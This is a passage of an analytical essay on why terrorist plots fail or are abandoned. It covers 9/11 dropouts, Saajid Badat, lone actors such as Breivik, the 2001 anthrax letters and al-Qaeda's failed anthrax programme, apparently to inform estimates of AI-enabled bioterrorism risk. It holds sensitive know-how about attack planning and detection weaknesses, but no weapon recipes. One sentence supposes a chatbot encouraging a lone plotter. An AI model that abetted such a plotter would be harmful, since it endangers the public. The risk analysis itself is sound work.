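Most of this evidence also comes from attacks in which the attacker would have died or had to watch someone else die. Simi and colleagues note that mass-casualty attacks usually put more distance between attacker and victims than a fistfight or a stabbing. That distance might spare an attacker some of what Waagner felt, and a weapon that does not kill its user would remove the fear that troubled Merari's subjects. Fear and revulsion could therefore be less likely to stop someone who wants to start an epidemic than a gunman or a suicide bomber.

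### Ties to other people

Mushabib al-Hamlan was a young Saudi who trained in al-Qaeda's camps in Afghanistan in 2000, swore loyalty to Osama bin Laden and volunteered for a suicide attack. Al-Qaeda sent him home to get an American visa with Ahmed al-Nami, a recruit who later became one of the 9/11 hijackers. Both men received visas that October, before they knew the details of the plot. Against orders, Hamlan insisted on calling his family, and his brother told him that their mother had fallen ill. Nami reminded him of his oath, but Hamlan stayed, took the visa out of his passport in case his brothers saw it, and went back to college. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who ran the plot, later sent a man to the college to change Hamlan's mind, without success.

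Michael Jacobson, who had worked for the 9/11 Commission, tells Hamlan's story in the Washington Institute's *The Bombers Who Weren't* (2008) as an example of the influence of family ties. But according to the Commission, Hamlan wanted to call home because he had begun to have second thoughts after getting the visa. His family may have given him a reason to act on his doubts and a place to go, rather than caused the doubts.

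The leaders of the 9/11 plot behaved as if family ties were dangerous. Mohamed Atta, the lead hijacker, forbade the others to call their families to say goodbye. Saudi officials told the 9/11 Commission that all but one of the Saudi hijackers had broken off contact with their families about six months before the attacks. Ziad Jarrah, another pilot, refused to cut ties with his fiancée in Germany and his family in Lebanon, and in the summer of 2001 he agonised over whether to withdraw. A fellow plotter, Ramzi Binalshibh, persuaded him to stay. Khalid al-Mihdhar left the United States in June 2000 to rejoin his family in Yemen, but about a month later another al-Qaeda member persuaded him to return to Afghanistan. Both men died as hijackers, which suggests that fellow plotters can keep someone in a plot despite the pull of family, a pressure that a person plotting alone does not face.

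Saajid Badat, a young man from Gloucester in England, got closer to an attack than Hamlan did. He trained with al-Qaeda in Afghanistan and Pakistan and returned home in December 2001 with a shoe bomb identical to the one Richard Reid carried when he tried to blow up a flight from Paris to Miami on 22 December. Badat was supposed to attack another US-bound aircraft. According to the NZ Herald, he had a ticket for 17 December and sent an email on the 14th saying that he had changed his mind. The Los Angeles Times' *Co-Plotter of 'Shoe Bomber' Gets 13 Years* reports that prosecutors said he never bought a ticket for the flight. He left the dismantled bomb in his parents' house, where police found it two years later.

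Badat gave different reasons at different times. He told prosecutors that he had wanted to "get away from danger and introduce some calm in his life". Testifying by video link in 2014 at the New York trial of bin Laden's son-in-law, he said his parents had told him he had "better not be" a suicide bomber, The Independent reported. The two explanations are compatible, since a man can become afraid and then find it easier to give up in his parents' home than among people who expected him to go ahead. Badat and Hamlan both changed their minds after leaving al-Qaeda's camps, when they were near their families and far from their handlers.

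### Doubt about the cause and its leaders

Some people give up because they stop believing. Omar bin Laden, one of Osama's sons, spent nearly five years in the Afghan camps but left al-Qaeda after 9/11. Jacobson quotes him calling the attacks "craziness" that had achieved nothing.

More often, though, the dropouts in Jacobson's account had lost faith in the people around them. Essam al-Ridi, an Egyptian who had fought in Afghanistan in the 1980s, resented taking battlefield orders from bin Laden and others with no military experience. His breaking point was a battle that al-Qaeda declared a victory even though many fighters had died, in his view needlessly. L'Houssaine Kherchtou was training to be bin Laden's personal pilot when one of bin Laden's aides refused him $500 for his wife's Caesarean section. Al-Qaeda then paid for a group of Egyptians to travel to Yemen to renew their passports.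 Kherchtou later testified that he would have shot bin Laden if he had had a gun.

Simi and colleagues heard similar complaints from white supremacists. Members became disillusioned when they saw others break the movement's rules, or when infighting took over. Some then began to question the ideology as well.

Jacobson's examples show people leaving an organisation, but none of them is known to have dropped a particular attack out of disillusionment. This makes disillusionment harder to document than fear or family ties. A member who leaves with a grudge can still damage a group's plans by exposing many of the others, whereas the group may lose only one attacker when a fighter loses his nerve. Jamal al-Fadl, an early al-Qaeda member who was unhappy with his salary, had worked on the group's unsuccessful attempt to buy uranium in the early 1990s. He embezzled about $100,000 and fled after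 bin Laden found out. He, Ridi and Kherchtou all became prosecution witnesses in the trial over the 1998 bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania.

### Leaders who decide against an attack

A plot can also end because somebody senior decides against it. The best-known example is a reported al-Qaeda plan to release poison gas in the New York subway in 2003. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Ayman al-Zawahiri, then bin Laden's deputy, called off the attack about six weeks before it was due. The informant who told the CIA about the decision did not know the reason. American officials speculated that al-Qaeda wanted its next attack on the United States to be bigger than 9/11.

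The story depends on anonymous officials and a single informant, and it is unclear whether the plotters could have carried out their plan. If the officials guessed correctly, it is also a poor example of restraint, since Zawahiri would have given up one attack in the hope of a worse one. Bin Laden reportedly made a similar choice when he held Ali al-Ghamdi, a Saudi recruit, back from 9/11 for a later and larger operation.

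Leaders' restraint is more dependable where they think killing many people would hurt the cause. Simi and colleagues found that some white supremacist organisations condemned violence as counterproductive, and that this steered members away from mass-casualty attacks before anyone had drawn up a plan. The groups Schuurman and Carthy describe, which stay just inside the law, do much the same. Such decisions leave little evidence because there is no plot to abandon. They also last only as long as leaders believe violence would hurt the cause, and they bind only people who take orders.

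### How often plotters change their minds

Hardly any researchers have counted how often would-be attackers change their minds. Binder's 32 abandoned CBRN plots are about 5% of the events in his database, and the true share is presumably higher. *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021), by the US Secret Service, covers 67 plots against American schools, but only plots that other people detected and stopped, so it would not include a pupil who planned a shooting, decided against it and told nobody.

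Investigators reconstructed the list of recruits for the 9/11 plot in unusual detail. According to the 9/11 Commission, al-Qaeda originally planned to use 25 or 26 hijackers and ended up with 19. Bin Laden apparently selected at least nine other Saudis who did not take part. A tenth man, a Tunisian with Canadian citizenship, may have been a candidate for 9/11 or a later attack.

| What stopped the candidate | Number |
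|---|---|
| Could not get a visa, or border officials refused him entry | 3 |
| Leaders rejected him or kept him for a later attack | 2 |
| Withdrew after airport security questioned one of a pair | 2 |
| Went home for a visa and did not return | 2 |
| Dropped out in Canada, reason unknown | 1 |

The two who went home were Hamlan and Saud al-Rashid. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed thought Rashid had either changed his mind or had his passport taken by his family. Rashid denied any part in the plot but could not credibly explain why his passport photographs turned up with those of three hijackers.

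Besides the pilots and two early members, 13 hijackers took part. With the nine Saudis who did not, that makes 22 recruits, of whom four, or roughly 18%, seem to have pulled out themselves. If Rashid's family stopped him by taking his passport, the number falls to three, or 14%. Officials and al-Qaeda's leaders removed another five, so recruits were slightly more likely to be stopped by other people than to pull out.

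This is one plot, and much of the evidence comes from the interrogation of prisoners. Before anyone counted them, the recruits had also said they were prepared to die, trained under artificial stress and sworn an oath to bin Laden, who had picked them personally. If a seventh or more of them still withdrew, the rate is probably higher among people nobody has screened. But al-Qaeda sent these men home to their families for visas, which may have given them more chance to quit than most plotters have.

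### Were they incapable, or afraid of arrest?

A sceptic could say that most abandoned plots end because the plotters cannot make the weapon work or think the police are about to catch them, and that they only later claim a change of heart. Clark and Guarrieri count inability as abandonment, which shows how easily these explanations get mixed up.

Some of the cases fail this test. The two recruits who withdrew after the questioning at the airport were Saeed al-Baluchi and Qutaybah al-Najdi. Baluchi refused to apply for an American visa because he feared that the embassy would put him on a watchlist. Fear of the authorities is still a filter, and evidently a strong one, but it depends on officials asking questions. The subway plot is also inconclusive because little is known about the plotters' ability or Zawahiri's reasons.

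Lack of ability is a less likely explanation in Waagner's case, since he needed only to pull the trigger. He was already on the run, so another crime might have added little to his fear of capture. However, the evidence is weak because he is the only witness.

Hamlan's case is good evidence that some people give up by choice. He had the training and the visa, and his handlers wanted him back. He could not have carried out the attack alone, but al-Qaeda never asked him to. The Commission's account contains no sign that the authorities suspected him before he gave up.

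Badat's case is the most convincing. He had the same device as Reid, and he admitted in 2014 that he had worn a shoe bomb on two flights on his way home. He said he did not set it off because he wanted to use it against an American aircraft, so he still meant to kill at that point. He changed his mind before Reid's failure, so the scare over shoe bombs cannot have been the cause. There is also no sign that he thought the police were close. He kept the explosives at home until they arrested him in November 2003.

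He had a motive to exaggerate his remorse, since doing so could shorten his sentence. But JURIST's *British citizen admits to airplane bombing plot* (2005) reports that prosecutors accepted a plea deal because there was evidence that he had withdrawn voluntarily. The judge agreed. A letter he wrote to his parents before the plot, about selling his soul to Allah in return for paradise, suggests that he had once been serious.

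The judge sentenced Badat to 13 years in prison. He said he would have recommended at least 50 if a jury had convicted Badat, and that he hoped others considering terrorism would see the benefit of turning back (AviationPros, *British Shoe-Bomb Conspirator Sentenced to 13 Years*). Even so, a 13-year sentence gives anyone who has quietly dropped a plot a strong reason to tell nobody about it.

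## What stops attackers who work alone

Saajid Badat abandoned his shoe-bomb plot after returning home to his parents, away from the al-Qaeda members who expected him to carry it out. A lone actor has no group expecting him to attack, but he also has no accomplices who could inform on him, argue with him about the target, or back out and leave him short of help.

A lone actor also gives the police less to notice. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of 476 American terrorist incidents in which groups took three times as many preparatory steps as individuals. The Islamic State came to see small numbers as an advantage. *Lone-Actor Terrorism Policy Paper 4* (Ellis and Pantucci, 2016) quotes a 2014 issue of the group's magazine that advised followers to involve few people and avoid complicated attacks.

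Working alone means that one person has to find all the money, learn all the skills and do all the work, with nobody to spot his mistakes or encourage him after a bad week. McCauley and Moskalenko find it puzzling that anyone manages this without comrades. They point to research on American soldiers in the Second World War, for whom not letting their comrades down mattered much more in combat than pay, medals or the cause.

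They suggest that two kinds of people may act without that support. The first are loners with a grievance, experience of weapons and often signs of mental disorder. The second are people who feel the suffering of others unusually strongly, such as Vera Zasulich, a Russian activist who shot the governor of St Petersburg over the flogging of a student she had never met. She first asked whether any group planned to respond, and acted when she heard of none. But she had planned with a friend, who was to shoot another official, and her own attack required only a pistol and a single visit. Outrage may sustain a person through an attack this simple more easily than through a year of preparation.

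Many lone actors did not choose to be alone. *End of the Lone Wolf* (Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues, 2019) describes Brunon Kwiecien, whom Polish police arrested in 2012 on suspicion of planning to attack parliament. He seems to have gone ahead alone only after failing to recruit a cell. David Copeland, whose nail bombs killed three people in London in 1999, may have done the same. If poor social skills or erratic behaviour put off potential accomplices, the people left to act alone may be worse than average at organising.

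### How many reach an attack

A project led by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, collected data on 98 lone-actor plots in 30 European countries from 2000 to 2014. *Lone-Actor Terrorism Analysis Paper* (Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues, 2016) analysed 120 of the 124 people involved. The project counted cells of two or three people as lone actors if nobody else directed or helped them, so the 124 include 45 people who had at least one accomplice.

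Of the 79 plots by a single person, 60 (76%) led to an attack. Of the 19 plots by pairs and trios, 12 (63%) did, but 19 plots are too few to show whether the difference is real. Of all 98 plots, 76% killed nobody and 58% injured nobody. Anders Breivik caused 77 of the 195 deaths.

The share that reached an attack is far higher than the 28% for mass-casualty plots in PIRUS-Plots, but the two figures are hard to compare. The RUSI team included any ideological violence, however small, and began its search with a database of attacks that leaves out plots police stop at the planning stage. The team acknowledges that it missed plots, especially those that plotters abandoned or authorities disrupted early.

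*Offline Versus Online Radicalisation* (Global Network on Extremism and Technology) covers 439 jihadists behind 245 completed or thwarted attacks in eight Western countries from 2014 to 2021. Hamid and Ariza sorted them by where they had mainly been in contact with other extremists. The table gives the share who completed an attack.

| Radicalised | Alone | In a group | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly offline | 60% | 19% | 29% |
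| Mostly online | 18% | 5% | 12% |

In both rows, people who acted alone were at least three times as likely to complete an attack as those in groups. The other figures in the report imply that about half of those acting alone did so, compared with 15% of those in groups. But when groups of people radicalised offline did complete an attack, they were 15% more lethal than individuals radicalised the same way.

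(Hamid and Ariza also give completion rates of 40% offline and 13% online. Those figures come from dividing completed attackers by thwarted ones, 68 by 170 and 9 by 68. The proper rates are the 29% and 12% in the table, so people radicalised offline were about two and a half times as likely to complete an attack, rather than three times.)

The low rate for people radicalised online fits the finding from PIRUS-Plots that trying to recruit others lowers the odds of success. Several of these people looked for help on social media and found an informant or an undercover officer, so they lost the main advantage of working alone and gained no accomplice. The numbers are small, though, as the percentages imply that only about 39 people radicalised online acted alone and about seven of them completed an attack.

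Eight others had no known contact with extremists, online or offline. All eight completed their attacks, but none killed anyone. Hamid and Ariza put people in this category only if the authorities had publicly described them that way, and officials may be more likely to do so after an attack than after a quiet arrest. These cases therefore may not show that complete isolation helps attackers evade the police but limits the damage they can do.

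The most successful lone attackers were not especially isolated either. Among lone attackers radicalised offline, 35% had radicalised friends or relatives and 26% had been foreign fighters. Schuurman and colleagues found similar connections in their 2018 study of 55 lone actors in Europe and North America. At least 62% had been in contact with other extremists, and 29% had help with their preparations. Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 and often appears in lists of lone actors, had help from Terry Nichols.

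### Telling other people

Loneliness may itself make people talk. Both the RUSI team and Schuurman and colleagues measured leakage, with very different results.

| What others learned | RUSI, 120 people | Schuurman and colleagues, 55 people |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme views, at least | 46% | 86% |
| A wish or intention to attack | about 30% | about a third, without specifics |
| Details of the plan | about 10% | 26% |

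The lower two RUSI figures are converted from Ellis and colleagues' findings that 44% of leakage revealed an intention to act and 21% revealed details of the attack. These percentages and the 35% that revealed only ideology add up to 100%, so they must be shares of the people who leaked.

Much of the gap between the studies probably comes from how the researchers chose their cases. Schuurman and colleagues started with an existing set of 119 lone actors, picked 43 whose planning was well documented, and added 12 more. People who talk a lot leave more documents, so this selection would push their figures up. The RUSI team relied on news reports and could not distinguish people who kept quiet from people whose remarks went unreported, which would push its figures down.

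Leakage helps only if somebody acts on it. Of the 55 people in the 2018 sample, 74% carried out an attack, although some of the attacks failed. If 86% had revealed their convictions, at least 60% must have both revealed them and carried out an attack. Leakage typically began months or even years beforehand, so there was usually time to act on it. More than a quarter were suspected of terrorism while they were preparing.

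People who hear an attacker's warning are often poorly placed to stop the attack. Among religiously inspired attackers in the RUSI data, 45% of leakage reached friends or family, and Ellis and Pantucci cite research showing that friends and family are reluctant to report someone they care about. Right-wing attackers leaked more often online (41%) than to friends or family (18%). Excluding people identified during or just after an attack, the authorities caught 40% of the right-wing extremists partly by chance, including one who came to their attention after he urinated on a train platform.

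Many harmless people also say alarming things. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 2,108 adults in Britain, the United States and Western Europe about their own lives and what they had seen others do. Among the respondents, 7.8% had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence, and 22.6% knew of somebody with an extremist ideology. In a subgroup of 706 who answered sensitive questions directly, 12.8% said they had expressed a desire to hurt others. The respondents came from a paid online panel, so the percentages may not hold for whole populations. Even if the true share of people who had witnessed a threat were a tenth as high, witnesses would outnumber attackers by many thousands to one.

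Leakage is therefore a weaker filter than the 86% figure suggests. It also misses the few lone actors who keep their plans secret. Schuurman and colleagues think these are among the most dangerous, and name Breivik and Ted Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", as examples.

### Mistakes and simpler attacks

A group can give each job to its most capable member, and members may notice each other's mistakes. Lone actors often lack skill and practice. Of the 55 lone actors in the 2018 study, only 15% had a military or paramilitary background, 35% had taken firearms training and 33% had practised shooting by themselves. Information on training and practice was missing for about three in ten.

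Training seems to matter. The RUSI team found that the authorities prevented 18% of attacks planned by people with military experience and 36% of those planned by people without it. Attackers with military experience also killed more people, an average of 2.29 each compared with 1.47 for those without it, or 0.68 if Breivik is excluded. Ellis and colleagues suggest that military experience may help people avoid detection as well as use weapons.

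Uncorrected mistakes are clearest in attempts to use explosives. *Analysing the Processes of Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues, 2016) describes 21 people who had downloaded training manuals. Ten of them later launched attacks with explosives, and only Breivik's directly killed anyone. The researchers question whether the manuals were accurate, but people with nobody to check their work could also have failed with good manuals, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. Other plotters gave themselves away through accidents. One injured himself so badly during a test that a helicopter took him to hospital, where his injuries made staff suspicious and led to a search of his home.

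Some people respond to difficulty by choosing an easier attack. A few of those who had downloaded manuals ended up using another weapon. Schuurman and colleagues noticed that lone actors tended to start gathering the means for violence before settling on a particular plan. Some may fit the plan to what they can do, so they could still be dangerous after a project fails.

In Europe, the outcome of a plot depended heavily on the weapon. All plots that relied on firearms led to attacks, compared with 92% of those with blades and 45% of those with explosives. Firearms accounted for 89% of deaths. Switching from a bomb to a knife would usually save lives, but switching to a gun might not. With either weapon, an attacker who had hoped to kill thousands would kill far fewer.

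### Anders Breivik's long project

Breivik killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo on 22 July 2011, then killed 69 more at the Labour Party youth wing's summer camp on the island of Utøya. Feldman (2015), reviewing Cato Hemmingby and Tore Bjørgo's *The Dynamics of a Terrorist Targeting Process*, asks how a man with little shooting experience and no knowledge of explosives could carry out these attacks. Part of Feldman's answer is that Breivik was determined. Evidence from Breivik's trial and the log in his manifesto suggests that he also had an unusual amount of free time and still came close to getting stuck.

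He claimed to have spent nine years on the project. That is doubtful, since he also claimed to belong to an order of knights, and Oslo District Court found no evidence that the order existed. He spent some of those years on other things. He moved into his mother's flat in 2006, when he was 27, and told the court that he then played World of Warcraft for up to 16 hours a day for about a year. He spent much of the time after that writing and compiling his manifesto of about 1,500 pages.

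He could afford to live like this because he had earned a good deal in his early twenties by selling fake diplomas, and he kept his costs down by living with his mother. By 2011 he was also borrowing on credit cards. Someone with a full-time job or children would have struggled to find the hours, as did the white supremacists Simi and colleagues studied. Running low on savings may even have helped him finish, because he could not put the attack off indefinitely.

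In May 2011 Breivik moved to a rented farm north of Oslo, where he worked by himself. His log describes exhaustion, setbacks and fear of discovery. On 11 June he wrote that he had prayed for the first time in a very long time. He planned rests and small rewards to keep up his morale. The work took almost 80 days, much longer than he had expected.

He also cut back his plans. He told the court that he had meant to carry out more bombings, but settled for one and a shooting when the preparations proved harder than he expected. On the day of the attack he ran hours late. Many of the staff had gone home by the time he reached the government quarter, on a Friday afternoon in the holiday season. Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister he had hoped to kill, had left Utøya before he arrived. Accomplices might have kept him on schedule, but they might also have revealed the plot.

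Working alone did not remove Breivik's reluctance to kill. He testified that just before the first murders on Utøya, his body tried to resist and a hundred voices in his head told him not to do it. He said he had trained himself for years to suppress his emotions. If his account is true, he felt something like the revulsion that stopped Clayton Waagner, but overcame it without anyone urging him on.

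Science Norway reports an analysis by the forensic psychologist Reid Meloy and colleagues, who found that Breivik showed an "energy burst", meaning more frequent or more varied activity, rather than a decline, shortly before the attack. The analysis also lists leakage among his warning signs, which seems to contradict Schuurman and colleagues' description of him as a man who avoided it. The difference is largely explained by timing, since Breivik emailed his manifesto to about a thousand people little more than an hour before the bomb went off, too late for any of them to stop him.

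Breivik himself is the source of most of what is known about his moods. He wrote the log for admirers and may have exaggerated both his difficulties and his discipline in overcoming them. The delays and the reduced plan are easier to believe because they make him look less competent.

### Does burnout stop many attackers?

Some lone actors plausibly run out of energy before they finish preparing an attack. Schuurman and colleagues argue that a person needs to believe an attack is feasible to stay motivated. Repeated failures could then wear down the will to attack, and a person working alone would have nobody to restore his confidence. Their research started from this idea but did not test it.

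Nobody has measured how often burnout happens, because studies of lone actors, like the plot databases, miss people who quietly give up. Everyone in the 2018 study had carried out an attack or reached an advanced stage before arrest. Hamid and Ariza included only people who completed an attack or were thwarted by the authorities, and the RUSI team expected to miss abandoned plots. *What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?* uses non-public information about British lone actors, but it has the same gap because it traces their behaviour up to an attack or arrest.

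The case for burnout therefore rests on individual stories and on reasoning about what long solitary work is like, and even the best-known stories are counterexamples. Breivik carried out his attack, and Kaczynski kept up his bombing campaign alone for 17 years, killing three people and injuring 23. Their cases show that isolation and a long project do not always make an attacker give up. But both men are famous because they persisted, so their cases cannot show how many others gave up.

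The low completion rate for explosives plots is also weak evidence of burnout, because arrests, accidents or lack of skill could explain why it differs from the rate for guns and knives. To separate burnout from these causes, researchers would need to find people who had started preparing, stopped without outside pressure and were willing to say so. Few would volunteer, as Badat's 13-year sentence suggests. Until someone does that work, any burnout rate used in an estimate of AI risk is a guess, and so is any estimate of how much a chatbot's encouragement of a lone plotter would change that rate.

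### The 2001 anthrax letters

Someone with the right job may not need a long private project. In September and October 2001, letters containing anthrax spores reached American news organisations and the offices of two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked with anthrax for many years at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, and that he had acted alone.

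If the FBI was right, Ivins had little in common with Breivik apart from working alone. Fatigue, lack of money and lack of skill would have been unlikely to stop him, because his employer had already given him a salary, a laboratory, materials, decades of practice and an ordinary reason to be in the laboratory. The sender posted the first letters only a week after 9/11. Investigators thought it suspicious that Ivins had spent unusually long evenings in the laboratory around the time of the mailings, but that extra work lasted weeks rather than years.

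The case against Ivins never went before a jury because he killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. His lawyer maintained that he was innocent. The FBI had earlier spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill. The government later cleared Hatfill and paid millions of dollars to settle his lawsuit.

The scientific evidence is also weaker than the Justice Department suggested when it closed the case in 2010. The FBI had asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review it. Their committee reported in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with a link between the letters and a flask in Ivins's charge but did not prove one. The committee concluded that science alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. It did not assess the rest of the investigation, such as Ivins's working hours and emails,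 so its report did not settle whether he was guilty.

Even if Ivins sent the letters, his case is weak evidence about how many people a skilled insider could kill. The letters killed five people, far fewer than the thousands that people fear from a biological attack. But the sender may not have been trying to kill as many people as possible, since the first letters told their readers to take penicillin.

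## What stops attackers who work in groups

A group can divide the work that exhausted Breivik and recruit the kind of specialist the FBI believed Ivins to be. Its leaders must then pay these people, direct them and check their work without attracting attention. *The terrorist's dilemma*, by the political scientist Jacob Shapiro, studies how terrorist groups control their members and whether those methods create weaknesses governments can exploit.

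### The trade-off between control and secrecy

In February 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri sent an e-mail to a cell in Yemen complaining about its accounts. The cell had received $22,301, he wrote, and very little of it had benefited the group's activities. Salaries had taken 45% of the money, though he had told the cell that others were getting only half pay. The cell had also made loans without his permission and spent $1,573 on a guesthouse for one man. Shapiro, in *Terrorist Organizations’ Vulnerabilities and Inefficiencies*, reports that the recipient responded by leaving the network.

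Economists would call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here the leader) delegates work to an agent (such as a fundraiser or supplier) who may have different aims and whose work is hard to observe. Shapiro gives two reasons to expect middlemen to care less about the cause than other members do. The most committed people volunteer for the most dangerous missions, so those who last long enough to reach the middle ranks tend to be less committed. Support work is also safer, so it attracts people who would refuse to fight. In Sageman's sample of jihadists, about 40% of captured local commanders received a life or death sentence, compared with 8% of support staff.

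Middlemen can keep some of the money meant for attacks and blame bad luck when an attack goes badly. In one of Shapiro's examples, a leader gives a middleman $100, with $90 for attacks and $10 as his wage. If the leader would become suspicious only if less than $70 reached the attackers, the middleman can safely keep another $20. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Underfunding in Terrorist Organizations*, use the same idea to explain why operatives are often short of money in organisations that seem to have plenty.

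Leaders can reduce this kind of theft in several ways, but Shapiro finds a cost in each.

| Method | Benefit to the leaders | Cost to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and expense reports | Show where the money went | More messages and records |
| Small, frequent payments | Limit how much anyone can take | More transfers and messages |
| Punishment | Deters theft | The punished member may go to the authorities |
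| Marriages and other close ties between members | Make cheating more costly | One arrest can expose many people |
| Payment by results | Rewards work actually done | Some extra messages |
| Screening recruits for commitment | Keeps out people who mainly want money | Fewer recruits and fewer skills |

Punishing members is risky for a group because it can drive them to the authorities. Jamal al-Fadl went to the American government to save himself and his family after al-Qaeda caught him embezzling.

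A rich group can avoid much of this risk by tolerating some theft. A poor group has to choose between wasting money it needs and taking steps that may expose it, which is why Shapiro recommends restricting terrorists' funds. The choice also depends on how hard the authorities are looking. Al-Qaeda kept support and combat roles fairly separate while it was based in Afghanistan. After it lost that base, the same people seem to have handled both logistics and attacks in the Casablanca and Madrid bombings. A cell that does everything itself needs less supervision, but it gives up the benefits of specialisation.

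Skilled middlemen might be more committed than Shapiro supposes, because they have better careers to give up than most foot soldiers. Shapiro replies that many of them live well. Captured documents from the Palestine Liberation Organization, for example, showed that attack planners received eight times as much as the families of those who died in the attacks. This is reasonable evidence about organisers and financiers, but weaker evidence about scientists, very few of whom have worked for terrorist groups.

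Groups can carry out complicated attacks despite the trade-off. For 9/11, al-Qaeda moved money and people between continents, replaced recruits who dropped out and kept the plan from most of those involved. But the scarcest skill in that plot was flying, which the hijackers could learn at commercial flight schools.

### How secrecy limits technical work

An ordinary laboratory can advertise for staff, ask other laboratories for advice and dismiss people who are incompetent. A clandestine group has to recruit mainly through people it already trusts. Anyone it approaches may report it, and anyone it dismisses already knows about the project.

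Shapiro observes that the best financiers are unlikely to be ideological purists, because purists rarely spend time learning to launder money. The same reasoning applies at least as well to microbiologists, who need years of training. A group must therefore either choose from the few microbiologists who are devoted to its cause or recruit others it has less reason to trust.

René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argue that building a biological weapon intended to kill many people would require a team from several disciplines, with both written and tacit knowledge. Some lines of research failed even in the American and Soviet programmes, which had such teams. Pita and Gunaratna think small independent cells are much less likely to assemble such a team.

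Secrecy also makes it harder for those people to help each other. Many clandestine groups are compartmentalised, so members know only their own part of the work. If the police catch one of them, he cannot reveal much about the rest. But a member who is stuck may not know that someone else in the organisation could help him, and nobody outside his compartment can notice his mistakes. The group therefore loses part of its advantage over a lone actor.

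Al-Qaeda was better placed than most groups to find technical staff. Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, notes that it deliberately recruited graduates, and that more than 10% of the detainees at Guantánamo Bay had some higher education. These detainees included doctors, engineers and pilots. He adds that recruiting graduates does not automatically enable a group to produce biological weapons, and al-Qaeda's attempt to produce them supports him.

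### Al-Qaeda's anthrax effort

In April 1999 Zawahiri wrote to Mohammed Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief, about a book he had been reading on biological and chemical weapons. He said al-Qaeda had become aware of such weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to produce. Leitenberg thinks he was referring to William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who had held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 to show how small an amount of anthrax could devastate Washington. (Leitenberg calls Cohen's prediction greatly exaggerated.) George Tenet, the former CIA director, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

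The project easily passed the first filter, its leaders' approval. Zawahiri and Atef started a chemical and biological programme in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. These figures come from files on two computers that a Wall Street Journal reporter bought in Kabul from a seller who claimed they had been stolen from Atef's office. If they are right, the whole programme began with less than a fifth of what the cell in Yemen had received, so the leaders' own budget limited it from the start. After several months, Zawahiri described the early work as "wasted effort and money". Leitenberg believes this referred to chemical work, not anthrax.

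The next obstacle was recruitment. Zawahiri had told Atef in April that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way forward, and a message in June suggested looking in educational institutions. Al-Qaeda found Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at a Pakistani government research council. He had a doctorate, knew the professional literature and could visit laboratories and conferences abroad without arousing suspicion.

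Ahmed travelled to Europe in 1999 and reported to Zawahiri by letter. He had failed to obtain either a dangerous strain of anthrax or vaccines to protect the staff. He complained about the lack of money and asked for more so that he could try another country. The main obstacle was access to the material, which depends on the people and institutions that hold it. Lack of money may have contributed, but Ahmed had a reason to emphasise it because he was asking for more.

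Al-Qaeda had found an expert in Ahmed, but he was also unwilling to do any of the laboratory work himself, according to Leitenberg, who studied declassified copies of the letters. Zawahiri was unhappy with Ahmed's results and attitude, and got rid of him in 2000.

This was a failure of control as well as of access. Zawahiri could not easily tell whether Ahmed was meeting real obstacles, making excuses or spending the money on himself. He would have needed another expert to judge, and he had hired Ahmed because he didn't have one. The letters he relied on for supervision later turned up at a half-built laboratory near Kandahar and a nearby training camp, and gave investigators a detailed account of the project.

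Al-Qaeda turned to Jemaah Islamiah, an allied group in Southeast Asia, for a replacement. Atef asked Khalid Sheikh Mohammed to find someone. Mohammed asked Hambali, Jemaah Islamiah's operational leader, who proposed Yazid Sufaat. Sufaat had a bachelor's degree from California and had been a captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps. He later ran a company that tested blood and urine for drugs.

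With Sufaat, al-Qaeda faced the other side of Shapiro's screening problem, as he was more trustworthy than Ahmed but less qualified. He had lent his flat to two future 9/11 hijackers, helped another al-Qaeda recruit enter the United States and taken part in a series of church bombings in Indonesia in December 2000. These acts proved his loyalty but also linked him to several plots that the authorities would later investigate.

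According to the 9/11 Commission, Sufaat began his work after the church bombings and spent several months of 2001 trying to cultivate anthrax near Kandahar. Skill and time were now the main obstacles. Leitenberg reports that Sufaat and Hambali apparently made four trips to Karachi to buy materials, and that the trips could have taken several weeks to a month in total. The laboratory does not seem to have been fully working when the war began.

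By another account, Ahmed and Sufaat had been working in parallel since early 1999, each reporting to Zawahiri and neither aware of the other. This separation would have protected each man if the other was caught, but it would also have kept the less qualified man from asking the other for help.

In October 2001 the United States and its allies attacked Afghanistan, and al-Qaeda abandoned the Kandahar laboratory. This filter was external, but al-Qaeda had triggered it through 9/11. Shapiro argues that attacks with a greater political impact bring a stronger government response, and in this case the response to 9/11 destroyed al-Qaeda's base for another operation.

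Sufaat fled to Karachi and then, on Hambali's advice, to Indonesia. Hoping to restart the project, he approached a relative of Hambali's who worked in the microbiology division of an institute there. Hambali may have expected a relative to be easier to persuade, or at least less likely to go to the police. The man refused, so recruitment was again the obstacle.

Pita and Gunaratna learned of the refusal from intelligence officers involved in arresting and interrogating Sufaat and Hambali. Their account does not give the scientist's reasons, so he may have objected to the plan, feared prison or doubted that it would work. Malaysian police arrested Sufaat in December 2001 and held him until 2008. Pakistan arrested Ahmed at about the same time but released him in 2003, saying it did not have enough evidence that he had supported al-Qaeda.

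### How close al-Qaeda came

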